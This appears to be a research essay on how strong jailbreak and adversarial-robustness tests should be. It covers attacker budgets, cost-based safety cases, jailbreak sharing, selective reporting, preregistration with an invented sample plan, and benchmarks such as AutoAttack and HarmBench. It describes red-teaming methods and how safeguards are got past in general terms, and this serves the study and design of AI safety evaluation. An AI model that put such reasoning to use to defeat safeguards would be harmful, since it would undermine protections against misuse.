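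This problem will probably get worse as models improve. If every new model scores zero on the limited test, as Gemini 4 Argon did against the three weaker attackers used by Kurakin and colleagues, the test can't rank them. Beyer and colleagues also used only automated attacks, and many of their 33 models were variants of the same few original models. A defence such as SAGE, which stops one attack far better than another, could easily change the ranking.

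### Forecasting ability at larger token budgets

Forecasting is less advanced for capability tests, where extra effort often means a longer run. If the model in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity example kept gaining about five points per doubling, it would rise from 30% at 50 million tokens to about 46% at 400 million. But its performance might level off before then, and we can't tell from the data up to 50 million tokens whether it will.

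Older models may be a poor guide to where a newer model's performance will level off. In the FrontierMath tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models stopped improving relatively early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A forecast based on the older models would have predicted that the newer ones would level off earlier than they did. The test set-up can also affect where performance levels off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off before the token limit when it received no feedback on its answers, but was still improving at the limit when it did receive feedback.

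*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (November 2026) separates wrong answers from those cut off by the token limit. This distinction is useful because more tokens could let the model finish an answer that was cut off. However, the paper covers budgets of only 128 to 4,096 tokens, and agents now use millions.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict a run's best score at later points from the scores in the first 5% to 20% of its budget. The main measure of skill leaves out runs whose best score never improves after the cut-off, and the paper reports those separately. Those runs matter just as much to safety testers, who need to know whether a model has reached its limit or is only temporarily stuck.

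Measuring partial progress may help predict what a stronger attack would find, much as Jones and colleagues measured small probabilities of failure before any failure occurred. On The Last Ones, the number of completed attacks would stay at zero up to 30 million tokens, while the number of completed steps starts to rise much earlier. The step count still can't show whether the model will get past a step it has never completed.

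## How strong should the attack be?

Researchers give four different answers about how strong testers should make their attack, depending on whether they want to judge a defence, protect a product from likely attackers, estimate the risk of releasing a model, or find weaknesses to fix. Testers would still have to choose an attack strength even if they could perfectly forecast what a stronger attack would find.

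### Assume an attacker with ample resources

Nasr and colleagues assume a well-resourced attacker who knows the defence because they want to find out whether the defence works, not how hard it is to break. Cryptographers similarly define security against every possible attacker within some limit on computation, but they set that limit far beyond what existing computers can reach. Nasr's team accepts a defence that relies on such a limit, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors could defeat in 24 hours.

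A defence that works only while its design is secret can fail if someone leaks or guesses the design. Evaluators can avoid relying on such defences by assuming that the attacker already knows the design. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that testing against an attacker with full access measures a defence's robustness most accurately. They consider this the right test for academic research because they think its main purpose is to improve models in the long run, not to protect a particular product today.

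Under this approach, a defence that takes an hour to break and one that takes a day both count as failures. That is reasonable for a researcher deciding which ideas to build on, but a company choosing between the two would want to know how long each takes to break.

### Match the attack to real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected that most tests of image classifiers didn't resemble any real attack. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen picture and could change it only slightly. A common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. But an attacker who wanted a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

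A realistic attacker isn't always weaker. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They changed the background as much as they liked while keeping the digit readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture also worked well, required no knowledge of the model, and typically took six tries.

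Real attackers also give up when an attack costs more than it is worth. An imperfect malware detector can therefore be useful if criminals would have to make expensive changes to their software to evade it.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. In July 2022, a security company's phishing detector flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of them before they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of company names, or left the logo out. These simple tricks didn't seem to come from gradient calculations, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody can be certain from the page alone. The sample also leaves out any attack that fooled the detector completely,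 because the detector wouldn't have flagged that page.

Attackers may never get the chance to run a long search. The same paper describes Facebook's spam defences, which are meant to block automated activity before the content reaches any model. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer of the system blocked them.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies reasoning similar to that of *Real Attackers* to software that detects intruders on a computer network. It argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit, because outsiders can't normally see such a model's gradients or send it test queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to this kind of argument that an attacker can run a very similar search without gradients by making random changes,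 keeping the best one and repeating. If attackers can see how the detector responds, a gradient-based test may be a quick way to find weaknesses that they would eventually find by guessing.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners. They found that researchers often give the attacker more access than a real one would have, but that all the threat models in the study applied in practice.

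Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but complain that researchers leave out costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% didn't mention cost. In a 2023 talk about the work, they added that only three of the papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work.

An attack that uses fewer queries may still take more human effort. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed competitor used 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the other competitor worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the dates don't show exactly how long anyone worked.

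### Treat the cost as the result

If the point of a defence is to make attacks too expensive, as Ehghaghi and colleagues argue, then the main result of a test is the cost of an attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) adjusts the attack success rate so that a success counts for less if it took more steps. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker can expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, including the cost of checking that it works reliably. It gives separate estimates for an attacker who drops poor candidates after a quick check and for one who tests every candidate in full. Both attackers choose from a fixed list, so neither estimate covers someone who invents a new technique.

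A cost alone doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how a developer could use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Their example concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who undertake a project to cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long this takes. The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

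harm = projects per year × damage per successful project × chance that a project succeeds

Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up the novice's time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, and so needs r/Q days for r requests. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the novice needs

r/Q + E(r)

days to get equally far, and some people will give up before then. To find how much harm the model adds, the developer subtracts the harm that novices would cause without any AI model.

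The testers should be more skilled than the imagined attackers, who are novices. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire testers for their skill, pay them for success and give them no shares in the company, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

### Look for examples instead of a rate

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some red teamers treat each successful attack as something to fix and think the success rate means little. Testers try whatever looks promising, so their attempts aren't a random sample, and another team would have tried different attacks.

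Rando and colleagues support part of this view. When the danger is clear and immediate, they see value in showing that someone can manipulate a model, even if nobody can measure exactly how harmful its answers are. Chouldechova and colleagues are less sceptical of rates, since they accept comparisons that meet their two conditions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites their work as a reason to give every attack within a subcategory the same number of queries.

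Testers who only want examples of failures should make the attack as strong as time and money allow. But if they find none, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, without an estimate of how often attacks succeed or how much effort a successful one takes.

### Simple tests and real threats

Schwinn and colleagues also distrust current success rates, but they want to make them more reliable by testing narrow behaviours that are easy to check, such as whether the model uses slurs. A typical jailbreak test instead measures both whether the attack changes the model's behaviour and whether a judge considers the answer harmful. Testers could also train a model to withhold a key until it receives a secret input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute a failed search to a weak attack rather than a safe model.

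They would also like researchers to focus on open models, and companies to keep fixed versions of closed models available, so that others can repeat the tests.

The same paper also includes arguments against its proposal. Simple tests can miss real threats, because an actual attacker has to deal with filters and account monitoring as well as the model. People discovered, without automated attacks, that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most of the leading models of the time.

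The history of image classifiers supports this objection. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the rule that attackers could make only small changes to an image began as a toy problem that was easy to score, and its inventors hoped that solutions would also work against other attacks. The best solutions mostly optimised for the rule and didn't seem to work against other attacks. Schwinn and colleagues present simple tests as a complement to realistic ones, which seems right, because a narrow test is good for comparing two attack programs but a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

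### Whose budget counts once a jailbreak spreads?

The effort of finding a jailbreak protects people only while each attacker has to repeat it. Suppose an expert spends 7 hours finding a universal jailbreak and publishes it, and 1,000 others each need 10 minutes to copy it. The average time per person is then less than 11 minutes.

Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people can look for jailbreaks after a release, and that people with no harmful intentions may find and share them. The developer in their example therefore keeps testing after release. Its testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and it pays people who report them and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. Attackers who share a jailbreak publicly then risk the developer finding it too.

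In one simulation with made-up inputs, a universal jailbreak suddenly removed all protection, and the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that could respond within one month would be in time. But the delay depends on harmful projects taking a long time, so it would be shorter if someone could do serious damage in a few days. Updates also can't protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

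Sharing jailbreaks also affects whether the attack budget should represent one attacker's effort or the combined effort of all attackers. Suppose experts need 7 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success at every moment. An expert who gives up after half an hour has about a 7% chance of finding one. If 100 experts each try independently for half an hour, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. Even if experts needed ten times as long on average, that chance would be about 51%.

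A test should use the budget of a single person or group if attackers keep their discoveries to themselves. If attackers share them, the test has to represent the total time everyone spends searching, which a small team could hardly match before release.

### How quickly does a realistic budget go out of date?

A budget that matches today's attackers may soon be too small. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who argued in 2022 that engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious pattern was more expensive for criminals than calculating an adversarial example. Coding agents can now do some of that engineering, so sophisticated attacks may become cheap enough for criminals who used to rely on blurred logos.

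Expectations about testers have also become outdated quickly. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues noted that researchers had broken more than 50 published image defences, but thought this was unlikely to happen for language models because the work would take too many resources. That October, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defences. The concern about resources was still reasonable, since Nasr's team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

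Automated attackers also improve with the models behind them, as Kurakin and colleagues found, and falling prices let a fixed budget buy more tries. Suppose the price of computation halves every six months. After a year, the same money buys four times as many tries. An attack that had a 10% chance of success within the original budget would then have a 34% chance, if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed.

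Developers can deal with this by repeating the test for as long as the model is available, using testers who have access to the newest AI tools. Testing against a much stronger attacker than any that exists today also keeps the results valid for longer, but it is hard to know how much longer.

### Can a test be too strong?

A developer that tries to stop every conceivable attack may give up more usefulness than the extra safety is worth. Rando and colleagues note that refusing every request makes a model safe but useless. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious estimates will raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

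How much usefulness to give up depends partly on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence lowers a classifier's accuracy by c points on ordinary pictures and raises it by g points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy only if the share of attacked pictures is greater than

c / (c + g)

With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 39, the break-even share is about 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues report the same break-even point for one real defence. Another defence made the classifier more robust but was not the best choice at any level of attack. With a language model, the developer would also have to decide how many wrongly refused questions are as bad as one harmful answer.

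Developers may also reject useful partial defences if they treat every successful attack as a reason to start again. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A filter that stops 90% of casual misuse but no experts would fail a worst-case test, yet it could prevent most of the harm if casual users cause most of it. It would prevent much less if experts published their jailbreaks.

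Developers still have reason to run the strongest attack their resources allow, because a weaker one would only hide the defence's limits. They can keep a partial defence after the test, as long as they are honest about what it does.

### A safeguard that takes an expert 7 hours to defeat

Suppose an expert needs 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak for a model that could help a novice with a dangerous project. The four approaches would lead to different verdicts on this model.

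| Approach | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assume ample resources | The safeguard doesn't work, and 70 hours would make no difference. | The jailbreak needed access that the threat model rules out, or its answers turn out to be useless. |
| Match real attackers | The safeguard may deter a curious user but not a determined group. | Evidence shows how long real attackers persist, or that they have an easier route. |
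| Treat the cost as the result | The safeguard is good enough if the delay keeps the expected harm below the limit. | The jailbreak works for longer or shorter than the developer assumed, or someone shares it. |
| Look for examples | The expert found a weakness, and the developer should fix it. | Several experts repeat the search under the same conditions, which would start to make the time comparable. |

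The 7 hours may matter little if attackers have an easier option. If a model with public weights gave the same help, few attackers would bother attacking this one, just as few would paint a subtle pattern on a stop sign they could knock over. Making the safeguard ten times stronger would then prevent little harm.

If there is no easier route, the effect depends heavily on how long each jailbreak keeps working. Suppose the project takes a novice 60 working days with an unprotected model, and novices give up at a steady rate, so that 37% of them last the full 60 days. A novice takes 70 hours, or almost nine working days, to find a jailbreak, which is ten times as long as the expert takes. Each time the developer blocks a jailbreak, finding another takes just as long.

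| How long each jailbreak works | Jailbreaks needed | Total working days | Novices who last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard to get past | 0 | 60 | 37% |
| The whole project | 1 | 69 | 32% |
| 20 days of work on the project | 3 | 86 | 24% |
| 5 days of work on the project | 12 | 165 | 6% |
| 1 day of work on the project | 60 | 585 | under 0.01% |

The expert takes 7 hours in every row with a safeguard, but the number of novices who finish falls by between about a seventh and nearly all. If someone shares a working jailbreak, novices spend almost no time searching for one, and the share who finish returns to about 37% for as long as working jailbreaks remain available.

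The bottom rows also assume, as Clymer and colleagues do, that novices can use only a few answers a day because they spend the rest of their time on the project itself. If a novice could get every useful answer on the first day, blocking the jailbreak the next morning would be too late, and the safeguard would add only the first nine days, however quickly the developer responded.

The 7 hours may also be a poor estimate of how long another expert would need. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a single 7-hour search gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 277 hours for the average time. If ten experts searched separately and averaged 7 hours, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 15 hours.

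## Would fixing the effort in advance prevent selective reporting?

Whichever approach testers follow, they have to choose specific numbers, such as 100 attempts or 7 hours. If they choose them after seeing some results, they can pick the ones that give the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing. Preregistration would make them choose before seeing any results. How much this would help depends partly on why so many tests are weak.

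### Cost, convention and motive

Some tests are weak because strong attacks take money and skilled people, and the testers didn't have enough of them. Others are weak by convention. He et al. point out that many evaluations run each attack with its original search settings, which gives the attacks unequal budgets even if nobody meant to favour one. But researchers may also search less hard once they have the result they want.

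Effort can also differ by accident. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a language model attacked three commercial models, but the attacker sometimes refused to continue. As a result, three of the ten possible rounds of attack on Gemini did not take place. The paper therefore warns against comparing Gemini's jailbreak rate of 20% with Claude's 40%.

Cost, convention and motive should produce different patterns of testing. If cost is the main problem, well-funded teams should run much stronger tests than others, and tests should get stronger as computing gets cheaper. If convention is the main problem, researchers should copy the settings of earlier papers whether or not this helps their case. If motive matters, a defence's inventors should find fewer successful attacks than outsiders with the same skill and budget, and should tend to stop testing just after a favourable result. An experiment could test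 the effect of motive directly by giving several teams the same model and budget, then paying half of them to break it and half to show that it holds.

Little evidence of this kind exists. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences with attacks simpler than the inventors' own, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain why the inventors missed these attacks. But habit or inexperience could explain it as easily as wishful thinking.

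Comparisons between organisations don't settle the question either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results into a common format. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups. The organisations' motives could explain some of the gaps, but so could different settings or ordinary sampling variation.

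Fixing the effort in advance stops people from ending a search at a convenient moment, whatever their reason. It doesn't give a poorly funded team more computing power, and a team that registers a conventional but weak attack setting will still run a weak test.

### Unequal tuning in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have had a similar problem when comparing methods. Most methods have settings that someone has to tune by trying different combinations. If a new method gets 100 tries and an old one gets five, the new one may win because it was tuned more.

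*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Each kind received the same large tuning budget. Most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat a version from 2014. Some of the reported progress may therefore have come from extra computation.

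*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found much the same in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together. Researchers had often compared a new method on a powerful network with an old method on a weaker one, and some had used the test data to guide training. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each one automatically, the newest methods were at best slightly better than ones more than a decade old.

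The advantage tended to go to the new method, which random mistakes wouldn't explain, but neither study proves that anyone favoured their own method on purpose. A new jailbreak could gain the same advantage when its inventor runs older jailbreaks at their default settings.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best result for every tuning budget up to the largest one used. If a share F(v) of randomly chosen settings score v or less, the chance that the best of n settings scores v or less is F(v)ⁿ. Researchers can use this to calculate the expected best score for each n from tries they have already made. In one comparison of text classifiers, a simple statistical model did better with up to about ten tries, and a neural network did better with more. Reporting only one budget would have hidden this reversal. A budget curve for a jailbreak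 likewise shows changes that a result at one budget would hide.

### Selection by chance alone

Selective reporting can distort results even if every attack gets equal effort. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and each is tested on 50 requests, their measured rates will differ by chance. The expected lowest rate is 13.6% and the expected highest is 26.7%.

The inventor of a defence who reports only the lowest rate makes the model look about a third safer than it is, while the inventor of an attack who reports only the highest makes it look about a third more vulnerable. A larger test reduces the problem. With 500 requests per attack, we would expect the lowest and highest rates to be about 18% and 22%.

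Testers often have good reason to pick the strongest attack, since a real attacker would. They can get an unbiased estimate of its success rate by choosing the attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another. In this example, the chosen attack's expected success rate on new requests would fall back to 20%.

### A preregistered study with 60,112 answers

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold instead of answering directly. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive. The plan set out the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the main statistical methods. Under the plan, any difference within 2 percentage points would count as practically zero.

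The study measured bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Nobody attacked the models, so the results concern scoring and set-up more than attack strength. Six models each answered 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

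One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another added a critic. Each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the registered margin. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers, and it lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Part of that drop may have come from the test itself, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras restored the options. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

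Gringras also listed 29 choices in the analysis that researchers could reasonably make differently, and planned to try 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of them, but the main check varied three choices in 18 combinations and a broader one varied nine in 384. Map-reduce lowered the score in all 18 combinations of the main check, and in 249 of the 256 combinations in the broader check that included it. The finding is therefore fairly robust, although these checks left much of the original list untested.

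The choice of scoring method mattered far more for five exploratory findings, which weren't among the registered hypotheses. Gringras compared an AI judge with keyword matching and found that keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five. For example, keyword matching showed a 14.2-point fall on one measure for the model DeepSeek, where the judge showed a 3.6-point rise. It also showed intermediate steps leaking information 39.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the judge. The fifth finding, a fall in refusals of harmless requests, was similar with both methods, at 15.3 and 13.7 points.

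The plan had named the AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used keyword scoring instead. Registration didn't prevent the change, but it gave readers a way to spot it, and Gringras later re-scored the answers with that judge.

The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras has since corrected. One of the uncorrected departures directly affected effort, because a configuration error limited answers in the scaffolds to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Gringras also had to replace the original sycophancy questions, which turned out not to measure sycophancy. Registration also makes failed predictions harder to hide, and only one of the four predictions about particular benchmarks came true.

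Planning a study in advance can't remove every source of bias. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points. Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model.

### Proposals to make registration normal

Gringras describes preregistration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that a leading machine learning conference held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, that the workshops attracted few submissions, and that AI conferences and journals did not require registration.

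Reuel and colleagues looked for a link to a preregistration in their records of 635 benchmarks and found none. Their software fills most fields from existing databases, so this may be partly because those databases don't record registrations. They also found that no result for AI agents included a record of the limits on the run, so a reader usually couldn't tell how much effort a score had taken.

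The proposed Evaluation Cards combine what is known about a benchmark, a model and a test run in one record and show readers what is missing. They cover information that authors normally publish, and leave pilot runs and advance commitments to registries. A card can therefore show that nobody reported the token limit, but not whether the testers chose it after seeing the results.

Vaccaro offers a registration template that covers this gap. In it, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They also disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

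Some economists have objected that registration is pointless when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is necessary because experiments are so quick and cheap. Published code lets others repeat the final test but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones, so publishing it isn't enough. The economists are partly right about public models, because a sceptical reader can cheaply run a stronger test, but nobody outside the company can do that with an unreleased model.

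Researchers can also undermine preregistration by trying out a plan on an existing model before they register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested 11 set-ups on two tasks where the true answer was "no effect". When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

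The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck alone could produce a figure close to 72.7%. In that task, models judged which of two days of eating contained fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. A set-up counted as misleading if the model chose the second day in at least 53 pairs. Random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and so would fail to repeat the result about 69% of the time.

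Outside safety testers could still fix their effort in advance by registering it before they get access to a new model. The developer couldn't, because it can try attacks on the model throughout training. The testers would also need permission to adapt their attack to the new model, because attacks that succeed on one model often fail on others, as Jain and colleagues found. An attack developed on an older model and left unchanged could make the new one look safer than it is.

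### Fixing the limits but not the moves

The main objection to registering an attack is that nobody can write out an adaptive attack beforehand. A plan that listed every prompt would make the attack static and weaken the test.

However, testers can register in advance how much they may spend, what access they have, who judges the answers, when they will stop and what they will report, and leave everything else open, including the attacks they try. Talokar and colleagues tested agents in roughly this way, with fixed limits on strategies and turns but not on what the attacker sent.

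Testers can also register decisions that depend on early results. Vaccaro allows this if the researchers state the rule in advance. For example, testers might register a plan to spend their remaining hours on a different attack if the first one works on fewer than 5% of practice requests.

Registration can also happen in two stages. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a protocol in which model developers first register the problem, the data and the measure of success. After developing the model, they register the finished method before they open the test data. Jailbreak testers could similarly develop an attack freely on practice requests, deposit a sealed description of it, and then use it on requests they had never tried. This would also remove the selection bias in the example of the five attacks.

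The rules need to be precise enough to settle arguments later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against universal jailbreaks, describes human tests in which participants looked for one jailbreak that worked on eight questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The testers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

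That paper also has a rule for measuring effort. It counts only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the filters, because the others may have been using their free access for something else. A different threshold would change the number of queries counted, and so the apparent strength of the test. It is better to choose such a threshold before anyone knows which one gives the more impressive total.

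### Stopping at a convenient moment

Without a stopping rule, testers who check their results along the way can stop when they like what they see. Suppose an attack truly works on 20% of requests, and a tester plans to try up to 50 requests, checking the success rate after every ten. The table shows the chance of a misleading result.

| Result the tester hopes for | Chance if the tester always tries all 50 | Chance if the tester stops as soon as it appears |
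|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower | 5% | 43% |
| 30% or higher | 6% | 40% |

Someone defending the model and someone attacking it could therefore run the same test honestly, stop at different moments, and report rates at least 20 points apart.

Stopping at the first success causes a different error. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, a tester who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts will on average report a success rate of about 26%. The average is too high because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%, while a long run of failures can't bring the estimate below zero to balance it.

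Testers who fix a budget in advance don't have to use all of it. To find out whether a request can succeed within 100 attempts, they lose no information by stopping at the first success, as long as they continue to 100 when there isn't one. They then have to report the result as the share of requests broken within 100 attempts, not as a rate per attempt.

### A sample registration for a jailbreak test

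The invented example below would fit on a page. Its numbers are only illustrations, and its standard for a successful answer is based on *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | On what share of 200 harmful requests can an outsider with ordinary chat access get a harmful answer within 100 attempts? |
| Work so far | We tried four attacks on 30 practice requests, using the previous version of the model. We attach all the results. Nobody on the team has sent any of the 200 test requests to the new version. |
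| Target | Model X, version of 1 March, with all its public safeguards on and at its default reasoning setting. |
| Attackers | Two people with at least two years' experience, and one automated attacker. They have 40 hours each to prepare on the practice requests. |
| Access | Text answers only. The attackers may read the developer's public description of the safeguards but can't see filter scores. |
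| Limits | For each request, 100 calls to the target, including refusals, and 500 calls to helper models. |
| Moves | The attackers may use and change any method within these limits. |
| Judge | A named AI judge flags possible successes. Two people then read each flagged answer without knowing which attack produced it. It counts if both give it at least half the score of an answer from an unprotected model. |
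| Stopping rule | We stop work on a request after its first confirmed success or after 100 calls. We repeat calls that fail for technical reasons. If the provider suspends our account, we report the remaining requests as unfinished. |
| Pass mark | We will say that the model met its target only if we finish all 200 requests and the 95% upper limit on the success rate is below 5%. This allows at most four successes. |
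| Reporting | We will publish the success rate after every number of calls from 1 to 100, the hours spent, each attack used and any change to this plan. We will do so within 60 days, whatever the result. |

The entry for moves is the shortest, although it covers most of the attackers' work. The pass mark prevents the developer from seeing six successes out of 200 and only then deciding that 3% is acceptable.

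The testers should keep parts of the plan private until they finish. A developer that knew the 200 requests could block those and leave similar ones open. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a general protocol for AI evaluations, allows either a public registration or a private one that selected outsiders can check. The evaluators then file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

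### What a developer could still do

A developer could register a weak test and follow it exactly. If the test allowed only ten attempts per request, registration would let readers see that limit but wouldn't justify it.

The developer could also run private tests to find an effort limit that gives favorable results, then register that limit. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose such pilots, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks them to report all pilot findings and the changes they led to. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie on the registration form, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier. That is true only if somebody can check what was written, and the developer of an unreleased model may hold the only records of earlier runs.

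Carro and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to let reviewers demand changes to a plan. Even small changes mean that a developer that has already run the test can't safely pretend it hasn't, because the old results may not fit the revised plan. For example, a reviewer could replace 20 of the requests or raise the limit from 100 attempts to 120. This works only if the review happens before the test and the developer has to accept the changes.

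Finally, the developer could leave an unwelcome result unpublished. If it registered five equally strong tests and published only the lowest result, the model would look safer than it is, even though each test followed its plan.

Technical proof of a plan's date doesn't prevent selective reporting. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding page for a project that builds tools for such proof, proposes commitments that would reveal any later change to a plan. These could prove that the published plan is the original, but not how many other plans the developer had made.

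### Registries, independent testers and full budget curves

An outside registry can expose missing results if testers have to register every test and the public can see the list. Medicine partly works this way, since most countries require drug developers to register their trial plans with regulators, according to Carro and colleagues. For AI research, Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they registered their study, and funding agencies to consider making registration a condition of a grant. Neither would have much effect on a company that publishes safety results on its own website, so getting developers to register tests would probably require a legal duty or a contract with their testers. Registering an attack also doesn't show whether it was any good.

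Independent testers are a better remedy for weak attacks, since they don't benefit from a low success rate and can choose a stronger method. But they may benefit from a high rate, so they should register their limits on effort too. They are also scarce. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

The easiest remedy is to report the result at every budget tried. A team that has made up to 100 attempts per request already has the data for every smaller number, so it can plot the success rate against the number of attempts without running anything new. Readers can then choose the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about, and the team can't hide a steep rise by reporting only the result after ten attempts. The curve still wouldn't show what would have happened after 100 attempts, or with an attack the team dropped. The team should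 list its abandoned attacks next to the curve and have someone outside the team choose the largest budget before the test begins.

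## Would a common standard of effort make results comparable?

Registration holds a team to its own limits, but two teams can register different limits and publish results that can't be compared. A common standard could name the attacks every tester must run, set the budget every tester must use, or require only that testers report what they did. None of these would make results fully comparable. Testers may run the same attacks with different numbers of attempts, and even those who make the same number of attempts may differ in skill. A reporting rule lets readers see how much effort each tester made but doesn't change that effort.

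### One set of attacks for image classifiers

Image classifier researchers have used a common standard the longest. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four automated attacks that run with the same settings on every classifier. Three use gradients. The fourth makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients, so a defence can't pass just by making the gradient useless. A classifier fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

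Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, used AutoAttack to rank classifiers under a fixed limit on how much the attacker could change an image, so the inventor of a defence could no longer reach the top by choosing a weak test.

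Adaptive attacks were still necessary because AutoAttack suits ordinary classifiers and can overstate the robustness of unusual ones. RobustBench excluded defences that give partly random answers or run a search before answering. Its organisers also invited outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks, partly to discourage researchers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. AutoAttack could prove that a classifier was weak, but any classifier that passed still needed testing by someone who had studied how it worked.

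### The same requests and judge, but different budgets

For language models, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (both 2024) gave researchers fixed lists of harmful requests and common judges. This removed two large sources of disagreement between papers but didn't equalise effort, because each attack could keep its own number of steps and attempts.

A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date as researchers publish new ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) tries to solve this with AI agents that read a jailbreak paper, write the code for the attack and connect it to a shared test. The agents reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them without any original code to work from, in an average of 28 minutes each. Under the original papers' conditions, the reproduced success rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

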